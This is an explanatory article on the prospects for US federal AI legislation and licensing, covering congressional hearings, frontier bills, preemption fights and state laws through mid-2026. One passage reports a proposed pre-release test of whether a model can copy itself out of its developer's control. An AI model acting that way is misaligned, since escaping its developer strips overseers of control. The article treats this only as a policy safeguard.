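# Will the US Congress pass comprehensive AI legislation or a licensing regime?

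## What such a law would be, and why Congress rarely passes one

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on artificial intelligence (AI), and companies don't need federal permission to train or release an AI model. Congress has debated a comprehensive law and a licensing requirement since May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked senators to license the most powerful systems. It has since passed a few narrow measures, including a 2025 law against sexual deepfakes. The states have moved faster. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted more than 100 new AI laws across more than half the states by 1 July of that year. Much of the argument in Washington is about whether Congress should add to those state laws or override them.

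### Three meanings of "comprehensive"

A comprehensive AI law is a single federal statute that sets general duties for AI developers or users, rather than targeting one harm such as deepfakes. Politicians use "comprehensive" to mean three different things.

A general statute would cover AI in every sector, from hiring to lending to medicine. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the usual model. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of bills, includes the closest American equivalents. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) require impact assessments of automated decision systems, and the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would let people sue over biased algorithms. Neither had passed either chamber when the tracker was last updated on 3 August 2026.

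A frontier statute would bind only the developers of frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models. Bills often identify these models by the computing power used to train them. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool would have no duties under such a law.

A "national framework" is often a bill whose main effect is on state law. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, comes in degrees. A federal floor sets a national minimum and leaves stricter state laws in force, while a federal ceiling sets a standard that states may not exceed. A state-law moratorium bans states from enforcing their own AI laws for a set number of years, whether or not Congress has replaced them. The American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act (H.R. 5388, introduced but not passed) pairs a temporary moratorium with a federal action plan. *Lawmakers propose AI framework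 that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal that would also put existing federal programmes into statute. Two members of Congress can therefore both call for a national AI law even though one wants more regulation than exists today and the other wants less.

### What a federal regulator could do

Frontier AI bills differ mainly in how much power they would give the government over a developer. Suppose a hypothetical company, Larkfield, has finished training a frontier model and plans to release it on 1 March. The powers a bill could give the government over Larkfield are listed below in rough order of strength.

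| Federal power | What Larkfield must do before 1 March | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Enter the model and its basic details in a federal register | Larkfield |
| Disclosure | Publish its safety policy, the tests it ran and the risks it found | Larkfield |
| Independent audit | Open its safety practices to an outside examiner | Larkfield, even after a poor report |
| Corrective orders | Make any specific fix the regulator demands, such as a stronger filter on questions about pathogens | Larkfield, once it has complied |
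| Power to block a release | Notify the regulator, give it access and wait out any review period | Larkfield, unless the regulator objects |
| Emergency shutdown | Build and test a means of cutting off access, in case an order comes later | Larkfield at first; the regulator can reverse it |
| Licence | Apply, submit evidence of safety and wait for approval | The regulator |

A blocking power and a licensing regime differ in what happens when the agency does nothing. Under a licensing regime, a company may not train or release certain AI systems until a federal body gives permission. If an overworked office has not answered by 1 March, Larkfield may release its model under a blocking power but not under a licensing regime. A shutdown order is more drastic in any single case, but the licence belongs at the top because it applies to every covered model, including harmless ones, and the developer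 carries the burden of proof. If the licence also covers training, Larkfield would have needed it months earlier, before it had a finished model to test.

Bills on Steptoe's list cover most of these rungs. The four described here had been introduced but had advanced no further as of 3 August 2026. The Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061) would require developers to register frontier models and give a federal security centre access at least 21 days before release. The wait resembles licensing, but Steptoe's summary includes no power to refuse release. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) combines disclosure and annual audits with a power to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Under it, the Commerce Department would license the outside bodies that assess developers, not the developers themselves. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) covers corrective orders and shutdown. Only the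 Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (H.R. 9442) involves approval before release, and it does so indirectly, by halting data-centre construction until Congress passes a law that provides for such approval.

### The route to enactment

After a member introduces a bill, it goes to a committee. The chair decides whether it gets a hearing and then a markup, the session at which members amend the text and vote on it. Most bills go no further because they never get a markup. In the House, the majority's leaders then control which bills reach the floor, where a simple majority is enough to pass them. Passing the Senate is harder because it normally takes 60 of the 100 senators to end debate and bring a bill to a final vote. Republicans began the present Congress in January 2025 with 53 seats, so a bill with only Republican support was seven votes short.

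A bill can pass the House by a large majority and still stall in the Senate. On 14 July 2025 the House voted 336 to 36 for a pilot programme using AI in consumer product safety, according to the bill history in What The Vote's *AI for Consumer Product Safety Act*. The bill went to a Senate committee, and more than a year later Steptoe still listed it as passed by the House alone. The Senate minority can also block a bill it considers too weak. In September 2026 Democrats blocked a House-passed bill on data centre energy costs, objecting that it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026).

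After both chambers pass the same text, the president signs or vetoes it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The president's view therefore influences a bill long before it reaches him. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI in September 2026 but no quick path to a law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as hard to reach while President Trump remained opposed to regulation.

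One of two ways around the Senate's sixty-vote threshold is budget reconciliation, which lets budget measures pass by simple majority. However, the Byrd rule bars provisions whose budget effect is merely incidental. A licensing regime's application fees would raise some money, but its purpose would be to control AI releases. Any senator could challenge it on that ground, and keeping it in the bill would then take sixty votes. In 2025, Republicans tried to pass a moratorium on state AI laws through reconciliation by tying it to federal funds, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

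The other way around the usual process is to attach a measure to a must-pass bill, one that Congress passes every year. Members usually use the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy. The version for fiscal year 2021, which became law over Trump's veto on 1 January 2021, included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which organised federal AI research. This route suits measures that few people oppose, because a disputed one puts the whole defence bill at risk and negotiators have good reason to drop it.

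The last obstacle is time, because a Congress lasts two years and every unfinished bill lapses when it ends. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next one, but it gets a new number and starts again in committee, even if one chamber had already passed it.

### Whether Congress can act at all

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said in a remark the Cato Institute reprinted that "this body has proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology." The best evidence for her claim is privacy, where Congress has twice come close to passing a general law and failed.

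On 20 July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (H.R. 8152) by 53 votes to 2. It was the first comprehensive privacy bill to leave a House committee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Landmark Tech Privacy Protection Bill Approved by House Panel*. Both opponents were Californians, as Pepper noted for an advertising trade association, and the bill would largely have displaced California's strong privacy laws. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker and also a Californian, refused to hold a floor vote on the text as it stood. But weakening its preemption of state law could have lost the bill support. Duball's *Pelosi opposes proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act* reported that the committee's senior Republican, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, called preemption essential and said two of her colleagues would reconsider their support if it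 changed. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the responsible Senate committee, was also dissatisfied with the bill, which lapsed in January 2023.

In 2024 McMorris Rodgers, by then chair of the House committee, tried again with the American Privacy Rights Act. A subcommittee approved a draft in May. The June version dropped the parts closest to AI regulation, a provision on civil rights and algorithms and a right to opt out of consequential decisions by algorithm (Akin Gump, *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup*). Civil rights and privacy advocates attacked the bill (The Record, *As backlash mounts, data privacy bill markup is canceled*). Republican opposition centred on its private right of action, which would have let individuals sue companies. Members formally introduced the bill as H.R. 8818 on 25 June (Hunton Andrews Kurth, *House Committee Postpones Markup Amid New Privacy Bill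 Updates*). On the eve of the 27 June markup, the Speaker and the majority leader reportedly met the committee's Republicans without their chair, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. A staffer announced the cancellation two minutes before the markup was due to start, Axios (2024) reported.

A Republican working group wrote a successor, the SECURE Data Act, which had a subcommittee hearing on 3 June 2026. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) shows that both old disputes remain. Democrats object that the bill has no private right of action and that it would preempt all state laws related to its provisions, at a time when 22 states have privacy statutes.

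This record supports a narrower claim than Blackburn's, that a general statute gives many people a reason to object and a handful of them can block it alone. In 2022 the bill won overwhelming votes in committee, but a Speaker whose state stood to lose its own law stopped it. In 2024 the majority's own leaders stopped that year's bill. The disputes over state law and private lawsuits carry over to AI almost unchanged. So does a compromise that Kirk Nahra, a privacy lawyer, suggested to Duball in 2022, which would bar states from going beyond the federal standard for five or ten years and then allow it.

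Some blame a lack of expertise instead. Congress set up its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give early indications of the benefits and harms new technologies might bring, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). The office closed on 29 September 1995 after Congress withdrew the money for its 143 full-time staff, according to its farewell notice (Office of Technology Assessment, 1996). Senator Connie Mack, who helped lead the effort to close it, argued that other congressional agencies or the National Academy of Sciences could do the work. John Gibbons, who had run the office for 14 years, called the closure "a very poor way to plan for our future". *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* records both positions. Mack was partly right, because the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has built up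 a technology assessment unit since 2002.

The loss of in-house expertise explains less of Congress's inaction than people who regret that loss suppose. Congress passed a major telecommunications law in February 1996, about four months after the Office of Technology Assessment closed, and a children's online privacy law in 1998. The privacy bills of 2022 and 2024 stalled over disputes that members understood. Limited expertise does seem to affect drafting. The AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477), for instance, would leave the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models are dangerous enough to cover. This is a sensible way to keep a law current, but members would have to vote for duties without knowing how widely those duties would apply.

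### TAKE IT DOWN and the case for narrow laws

The clearest evidence against Blackburn is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's notice. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025, so it didn't need sixty votes to end debate, and the House passed it 409 to 2 on 28 April.

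The act passed under unusually favorable conditions. The harm was easy to grasp, and teenage victims came to Washington to describe it. The sponsors came from both parties, Melania Trump campaigned for the bill, and large platforms such as Meta supported it. The act also avoided the two disputes that sank the privacy bills. It has no clause displacing state law and no private right of action, and it relies on prosecutors and the FTC for enforcement. By comparison, the related DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue people who make or spread sexual deepfakes of them, passed the Senate on 13 January 2026 but had not passed the House by August.

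Few other measures have passed. Steptoe's tracker of 3 August 2026 covers more than 180 bills and lists TAKE IT DOWN as the only one enacted. The list is selective and omits the defence authorisation for fiscal year 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025 with provisions on military and intelligence uses of AI, as Tech Policy Press reported. Several more bills had passed one chamber, mostly modest ones on AI training for small businesses or on terrorists' use of AI. Even a bill on a narrow subject can meet resistance when it touches state law. The largest of these bills, the KIDS Act (H.R. 7757), is a child-safety package that includes rules for chatbots. It passed the House on 29 June 2026 after revisions to meet Democratic concerns about privacy and state laws, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026) described. It then faced a competing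 Senate measure, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

Supporters of regulating AI piece by piece can point out that each statute addresses a harm people have already seen, and that agencies with some experience of the subject can enforce it. Congress does not have to agree on a definition of AI that will still make sense in five years, and it can fix one bad law without reopening the rest. The Sectoral AI Governance Act (H.R. 9125) would extend this approach by letting each agency write rules for algorithms that contribute to violations of the laws it already enforces.

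The method's weakness is that it depends on victims. It works for deepfakes because there were people to testify about them. It offers little against risks that have not yet materialised, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and the case for licensing is strongest for risks of that kind. Narrow laws can also be badly made. Civil-liberties groups warned, for example, that the 48-hour deadline would push platforms to delete lawful material. And each popular measure on children or deepfakes that Congress passes on its own leaves negotiators with less to offer in a larger bargain, in which one side would accept preemption and the other would accept duties on developers.

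## 2023 and 2024: the proposal to license advanced AI

Licensing entered the congressional debate on 16 May 2023, at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Several senators, two large AI companies and some of the field's best-known researchers supported licensing by the end of that summer, but neither chamber's official plan for AI included it by the end of 2024.

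### The hearings of May and July 2023

In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman suggested "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold of capability. Registration is a much weaker requirement than licensing, and Altman was firmer at the hearing, according to the transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). When Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for specific rules, Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also proposed that the government set safety standards, with tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself out of its developer's control, and that independent experts audit compliance.

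Altman thought computing power was the easiest way to decide who needs a licence, but he preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do. His examples were the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents. He wanted licences for the far more powerful systems he expected later, not for the models of 2023, and he wanted start-ups and open-source developers to work under lighter rules. (By 2025 he had turned against prior approval.)

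Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a critic of the AI companies, asked for a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives new medicines. A developer would have to show that a product's benefits outweigh its harms, and outside scientists would check the case. A monitoring agency could recall products after release. Marcus based the requirement on the number of users. He objected to releasing a system to 100 million people without external review, but he was willing to let developers try one on a million. His rule might therefore miss a dangerous model with few users, which Altman's would cover, but it would apply to a mediocre chatbot that half the country consults for medical advice.

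Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, argued for regulating uses of AI instead of the technology. Under what she called "precision regulation", Congress would define the riskiest uses, apply the strictest rules to them and require companies to assess their effects. Existing agencies would do most of the enforcement. Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, pointed out that people can ask the same general-purpose model for a joke or for help with election fraud, so a rule about uses may require little of the model's developer. Montgomery agreed with Senator Chris Coons that existing regulators lacked resources and some of the legal powers they needed.

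The law firm Pillsbury counted Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency. Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power, where building a plant requires a licence. Hawley objected that industries usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them, and he proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade. Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" any new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

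On 25 July the subcommittee heard three more witnesses, whose testimony is in a second volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked for licences for people and organisations, with duties to evaluate and reduce harm. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recommended in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023) that new models "have to pass a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and before release, and accepted that this might slow the industry substantially. He did not use the word "licence", but a mandatory test is very close to one if a government body decides who has passed. He suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, as overseer, but told senators he was open to any arrangement that was fast.

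Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported licensing and a national agency, but put more emphasis on what happens after a system is released. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) called for basic safety requirements "whose violation should result in removal from the market". If a system helped terrorists build a biological weapon, for instance, the company would have to withdraw it until the company could prove that this would never happen again. He argued that the threat of having to withdraw a product would give companies a strong reason to understand their own systems.

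### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

On 8 September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a "U.S. AI Act". Blumenthal called it the first tough and comprehensive blueprint for AI legislation and hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the outline's five parts as licensing, legal accountability, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

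Developers would need a licence for "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and for models used in high-risk situations such as facial recognition, according to the wording quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). The second category extended the plan well beyond frontier models, since a small company can build a facial recognition system with modest computing power. A new independent oversight body would grant the licences and could audit applicants, according to *Oversight of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell. Developers would have to test models before release, manage risks and data, and report incidents. The senators included conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff to address Hawley's fear of regulatory capture.

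The outline left the hardest parts open, with no computing threshold and no standard for refusing a licence. It also did not distinguish registration from licensing, and Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) describes the central duty as a duty to register.

The senators were more definite about liability. Under their proposal, the oversight body could sue companies, and so could private citizens harmed by an AI system, including through violations of their privacy or civil rights. Congress would also clarify that Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies. Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993), a separate bill to do this, in June 2023. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous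 consent that December, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected.

The outline's remaining parts covered export controls on advanced AI, disclosure of training data and of models' limitations, notice to people dealing with an AI system, and limits on AI products for children. *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the outline as proposed but not enacted. The two senators did not turn the outline's licensing plan into a bill before that Congress ended, and they introduced a different measure in 2025.

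Microsoft endorsed the outline within days. Its president, Brad Smith, told the subcommittee on 12 September that he supported licences for advanced models and high-risk uses, and an independent agency to oversee them (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). In May the company had also proposed licensing the data centres that run the most capable models. Google sided with IBM. In comments to the Commerce Department in June 2023, it opposed a single department for AI and recommended that NIST give technical guidance to existing regulators, such as those for health and finance.

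### Must review come before release?

The case for licensing starts from the risk of irreversible harm. Amodei told the subcommittee that AI systems could already fill in some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably, and might fill in all of them within two to three years. If he was right, a fine or a lawsuit after an attack would come too late to prevent the harm.

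*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, is the fullest early statement of the licensing proposal. Anderljung and colleagues write that licensing "may become warranted" if models begin to threaten public safety severely enough. They also argue that requiring a licence only for release might be inadequate, because someone could steal or leak a dangerous model before release. A licence for development could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training starts. Bengio made the related point that once developers publish an open model for anyone to download, a recall order can't retrieve the copies.

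In their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell identified several problems with the comparison between AI and medicines. A drug is a definite product with a known dose, but developers and customers keep modifying an AI model, and many firms share responsibility for the result. Regulators of medicines also have a fair idea of which harms to look for, while the possible harms of frontier AI are still in dispute. Carpenter and Ezell did not reject requiring approval for AI outright, and they thought experience with lighter rules and better testing could make it workable.

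Another objection, which draws on testimony from the licensing side's own witnesses, is that a regulator who insists on full knowledge before release may never get it. Altman said that developers learn to make systems safe by releasing them early, while they are still imperfect, and Amodei conceded that it is hard to find all of a model's bad behaviour "without first broadly deploying it". Marcus's reply was to expand access in stages, so that faults appear when a million people are using the system rather than a billion. That works for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it is much less reassuring for a model that could help one user in a million build a weapon.

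### Could a regulator tell a safe model from an unsafe one?

A licensing office has to approve or reject each model, so it needs tests that distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Amodei said the science of testing was "in its infancy" and that regulation would be a "rubber stamp" without better measurement. His company had spent six months with biosecurity specialists studying a single type of risk. Blumenthal mentioned another company that had apparently used graduate students for the same task. In 2023 a regulator would have had no agreed standard for deciding whether either evaluation was good enough.

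Neel Guha and colleagues, a group largely based at Stanford, developed the criticism in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They assessed whether the government could carry out disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and whether each matched the harm it was meant to prevent. All four depend on standards for qualities such as safety and fairness, on which experts have reached no technical consensus. The goals also conflict. Testing a model for racial bias, for example, may require sensitive personal data that a privacy rule bars the developer from collecting. A single licence certifying a model as safe, fair, accurate and private would hide how the agency chose between these goals.

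Supporters answered that the government should pay for the missing science and let the tests change as it improves. Amodei compared the situation to the early years of flight, when nobody knew what made aircraft crash. Russell cited nuclear power, where he said the design standard had tightened from one major core accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 million. He also doubted that any agency could match the roughly $10 billion a month then going to start-ups pursuing human-level AI, and concluded that developers should bear the burden of proof.

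The objection is strong against a licence that certifies a model as safe, but weaker against the development licence that Anderljung and colleagues describe. An inspector can check whether a company has secured its servers or keeps a register of incidents without knowing what the model will do. Such a licence would give less assurance that a model is safe, but regulators could administer it.

### Competition and open models

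Licensing is also justified only if its benefits outweigh its burdens. Bengio guessed that good regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100", but he didn't tell the senators how he reached that figure. Opponents made the more familiar argument that established companies welcome rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, accused AI companies of seeking a government-protected cartel and argued that open-source AI should spread freely. His firm invests in AI start-ups, so it had money at stake too. Meta, which gives away its Llama models, objected on similar grounds. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the *Financial Times* in October 2023 that regulating AI research would reinforce the dominance of the big technology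 companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, preferred to deal with harms after they occur, through recalls, consumer protection law and the courts. Opponents also said that delay would help China, an argument that became more prominent in 2025.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists with no product to protect, reached a similar conclusion in a June 2023 essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They expected the cost of training a given model to keep falling until enforcement would require monitoring a very large number of people. They also expected licensing to concentrate the industry, and a flaw in one of the few licensed models to affect everyone who relied on it.

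Supporters of licensing usually replied that a high threshold would exempt almost everyone. Altman wanted the regulatory pressure on OpenAI, Google and a few others, and saw some advantage in having only a handful of companies to watch at the frontier. On open models, Bengio repeated his colleague Geoffrey Hinton's question of whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if such bombs were software. Amodei thought the open models released by mid-2023 carried relatively limited risks, but he worried about their successors.

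The main weakness of a computing threshold is that dangerous models will take less computing power to build as algorithms become more efficient. Altman acknowledged that the threshold might have to come down as a result. If it stays fixed, developers will eventually build dangerous models beneath it, but if it falls, licensing will gradually extend to the universities and small companies that its supporters promised to exempt. A threshold based on capabilities avoids this problem in principle, but it requires reliable tests, which regulators lacked.

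### The case for dealing with present harms

Civil rights groups and researchers in AI ethics objected for a different reason. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues responded to an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. They argued that speculation about future superhuman systems distracted from harm that companies were already doing, including the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. They wanted lawmakers to require transparency and hold developers accountable. On this view, a frontier licence regulates the wrong thing, because software far below a frontier threshold, such as a landlord's screening software, can still discriminate.

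Some of these critics were open to review before release. In August 2023 the AI Now Institute, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center published *Zero Trust AI Governance*, which called for enforcing existing laws immediately, banning some uses outright and making companies prove that their systems are not harmful. Much of this is compatible with the Blumenthal–Hawley outline, which combined licences with private lawsuits. Amodei likewise presented testing as a framework to which Congress could later add checks for bias or misinformation. But the two sides disagreed about what to do first, and any coalition would have had to settle that.

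### How licensing dropped out of Congress's plans

Senator Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, ran a separate effort. On 21 June 2023 he announced the SAFE Innovation framework, which stood for security, accountability, foundations (meaning democratic values) and explainability. It listed aims but included no regulatory design. To work out the details, he and three colleagues held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December, mostly behind closed doors. At the first, on 13 September, Schumer asked guests including Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and reported that everyone raised a hand. The question was broad enough that people who wanted a licensing agency and people who wanted research grants could both say yes. Hawley refused to attend, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, criticised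 the exclusion of the press.

Advocates of strict rules did present their case. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), prepared for the 6 December forum on "doomsday scenarios", drew on his July testimony. But the resulting roadmap, which Schumer, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young published on 15 May 2024, included neither a licensing regime nor a new regulator. Its most concrete proposal was to raise federal spending on non-military AI research and development to at least $32 billion a year. The four senators asked committees to work out when a requirement to evaluate frontier models before release would be justified, the same question the hearings had raised a year earlier.

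Schumer said he would not hold back popular measures while waiting for a comprehensive law, and he left the drafting to committees. They approved several modest bills. One of them, the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), would have authorized in law the government's existing model-testing office, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it.

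The House rejected the idea of a central regulator more openly. Its bipartisan task force on AI, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, both of California, published a report with 89 recommendations on 17 December 2024. Members favoured an incremental approach and rules for each sector, enforced by the agencies that already oversee it. Obernolte often noted that the FDA had already cleared hundreds of medical devices that use AI, and he thought it easier to teach the FDA about AI than to teach a new AI agency about patient safety. This argument is persuasive for medical devices but weaker for a general-purpose model that might help with a biological weapon, because no existing agency has the job of examining such a model before release. The task force also noted that Congress could preempt state AI laws, and recommended further study of the rules that already applied.

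Industry support was weakening too. In November 2024 Microsoft's leaders issued a joint statement with Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz. They favoured regulating the misuse of AI and opposed new rules whose costs exceed their benefits, but did not mention the licences that Smith had supported fourteen months earlier.

One group of senators did put a form of licensing into a bill. In April 2024 Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and three colleagues from both parties' caucuses proposed federal oversight of extreme risks from models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with licences as one option. On 19 December 2024 Romney introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act (S. 5616). It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to examine frontier models before release and block those with inadequate safeguards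 against biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber misuse. The sponsors avoided the word "licence" in the title and left out facial recognition, bias and most other subjects in the Blumenthal–Hawley outline. Romney retired two weeks later, and the bill lapsed on 3 January 2025 without a hearing.

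## 2025 to June 2026: the attempts to override state AI laws

In 2025 Congress moved from debating licences to debating whether states should be allowed to regulate AI at all. After taking office that January, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety and asked his advisers for an "AI Action Plan" to keep the United States ahead.

The states had meanwhile begun to write general AI laws. Colorado passed the first in 2024, requiring developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. On 14 May 2026, before that law took effect, Colorado replaced it with one that companies must follow from 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The new law focuses more on the results AI systems produce than on the technology itself, as PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather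 Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) explains.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, the date AI Law Tracker lists. Illinois added a requirement for independent audits in July 2026, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026). None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

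### Altman's reversal

On 8 May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate to testify before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe and adopt a "heavy handed prior approval" process. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to the committee's transcript, *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Brad Smith of Microsoft, who had endorsed licensing in 2023, agreed with him. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said he did not think any Democrat on the committee was proposing European-style preapproval.

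Cruz's question was loaded, because the EU's AI Act does not make developers of general-purpose models obtain approval before release. Altman could have condemned the process Cruz described and still defended licences for a few extremely powerful systems, but he did not. When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, but added that policy could easily go too far and that he had grown more afraid of this "as I have learned more about how the world works". He wanted one light federal framework, and told Senator Cynthia Lummis that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules.

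His company had made the request in writing two months earlier, in a submission to the White House on 13 March. OpenAI (2025) proposed that developers voluntarily give the federal government access to their models and information about them in return for protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. The company counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year. Its proposal was narrower than the one the House passed in May, because it covered only one class of rules and only the companies that took part. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that preemption "will require an act of Congress".

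### The ten-year moratorium

The moratorium began as a think-tank proposal. In 2024 Adam Thierer, the R Street Institute scholar who had opposed licensing, called for a "learning period" modelled partly on a 1998 law that stopped states from taxing internet access. His version would have restrained the federal government as well as the states, by blocking any new general-purpose AI regulator and any new licensing scheme. At the end of the May hearing, Cruz asked the witnesses about a "10-year learning period", and Altman said he was not sure what that meant.

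House Republicans put the moratorium into their budget reconciliation bill. It would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (quoted in the Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*). *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) describes exceptions for laws that made AI easier to deploy and laws that treated AI like any other technology doing comparable work. States could still have enforced a general ban on deceptive selling, but not a rule requiring bias audits only of AI hiring tools. The bill left out the limits on federal regulation that Thierer had proposed, so Congress could still have passed a licensing law.

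The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the provision on 14 May, and the House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium. She was among the members who threatened to oppose the final version if the moratorium stayed (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*), which mattered because the bill had passed by only one vote.

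The Byrd rule was the first obstacle in the Senate, because a plain ban on state laws has no obvious effect on the budget. Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. States would have to comply with the moratorium to receive funds from a $42.45 billion broadband programme, to which the bill added $500 million (Inside Global Tech, 2025).

The two sides then argued over how much money a state would lose by refusing the condition. Cruz said it applied only to the new $500 million, which his office described as optional (Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*). Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that he was holding $42 billion in broadband funding "hostage" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, cleared the text, reopened her review and then approved it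 again, provided that the condition reached only the new money (Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025)). Two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bullock (2025), thought a court would probably still read the wording as covering the whole programme, in which case a rural state that refused could lose its money for connecting farms as well as a modest new grant.

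Meta and Microsoft had made the pause a top priority, and Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The pause also had the support of the trade association TechNet and Andreessen Horowitz, which wanted Congress to govern how companies build models and the states to police harmful uses. Anthropic opposed the pause. Amodei wrote in June that a ten-year ban was too blunt for a technology changing so quickly, and he asked for a federal transparency standard instead. Other opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, by Inside Privacy's count, along with unions, civil rights groups and religious organisations.

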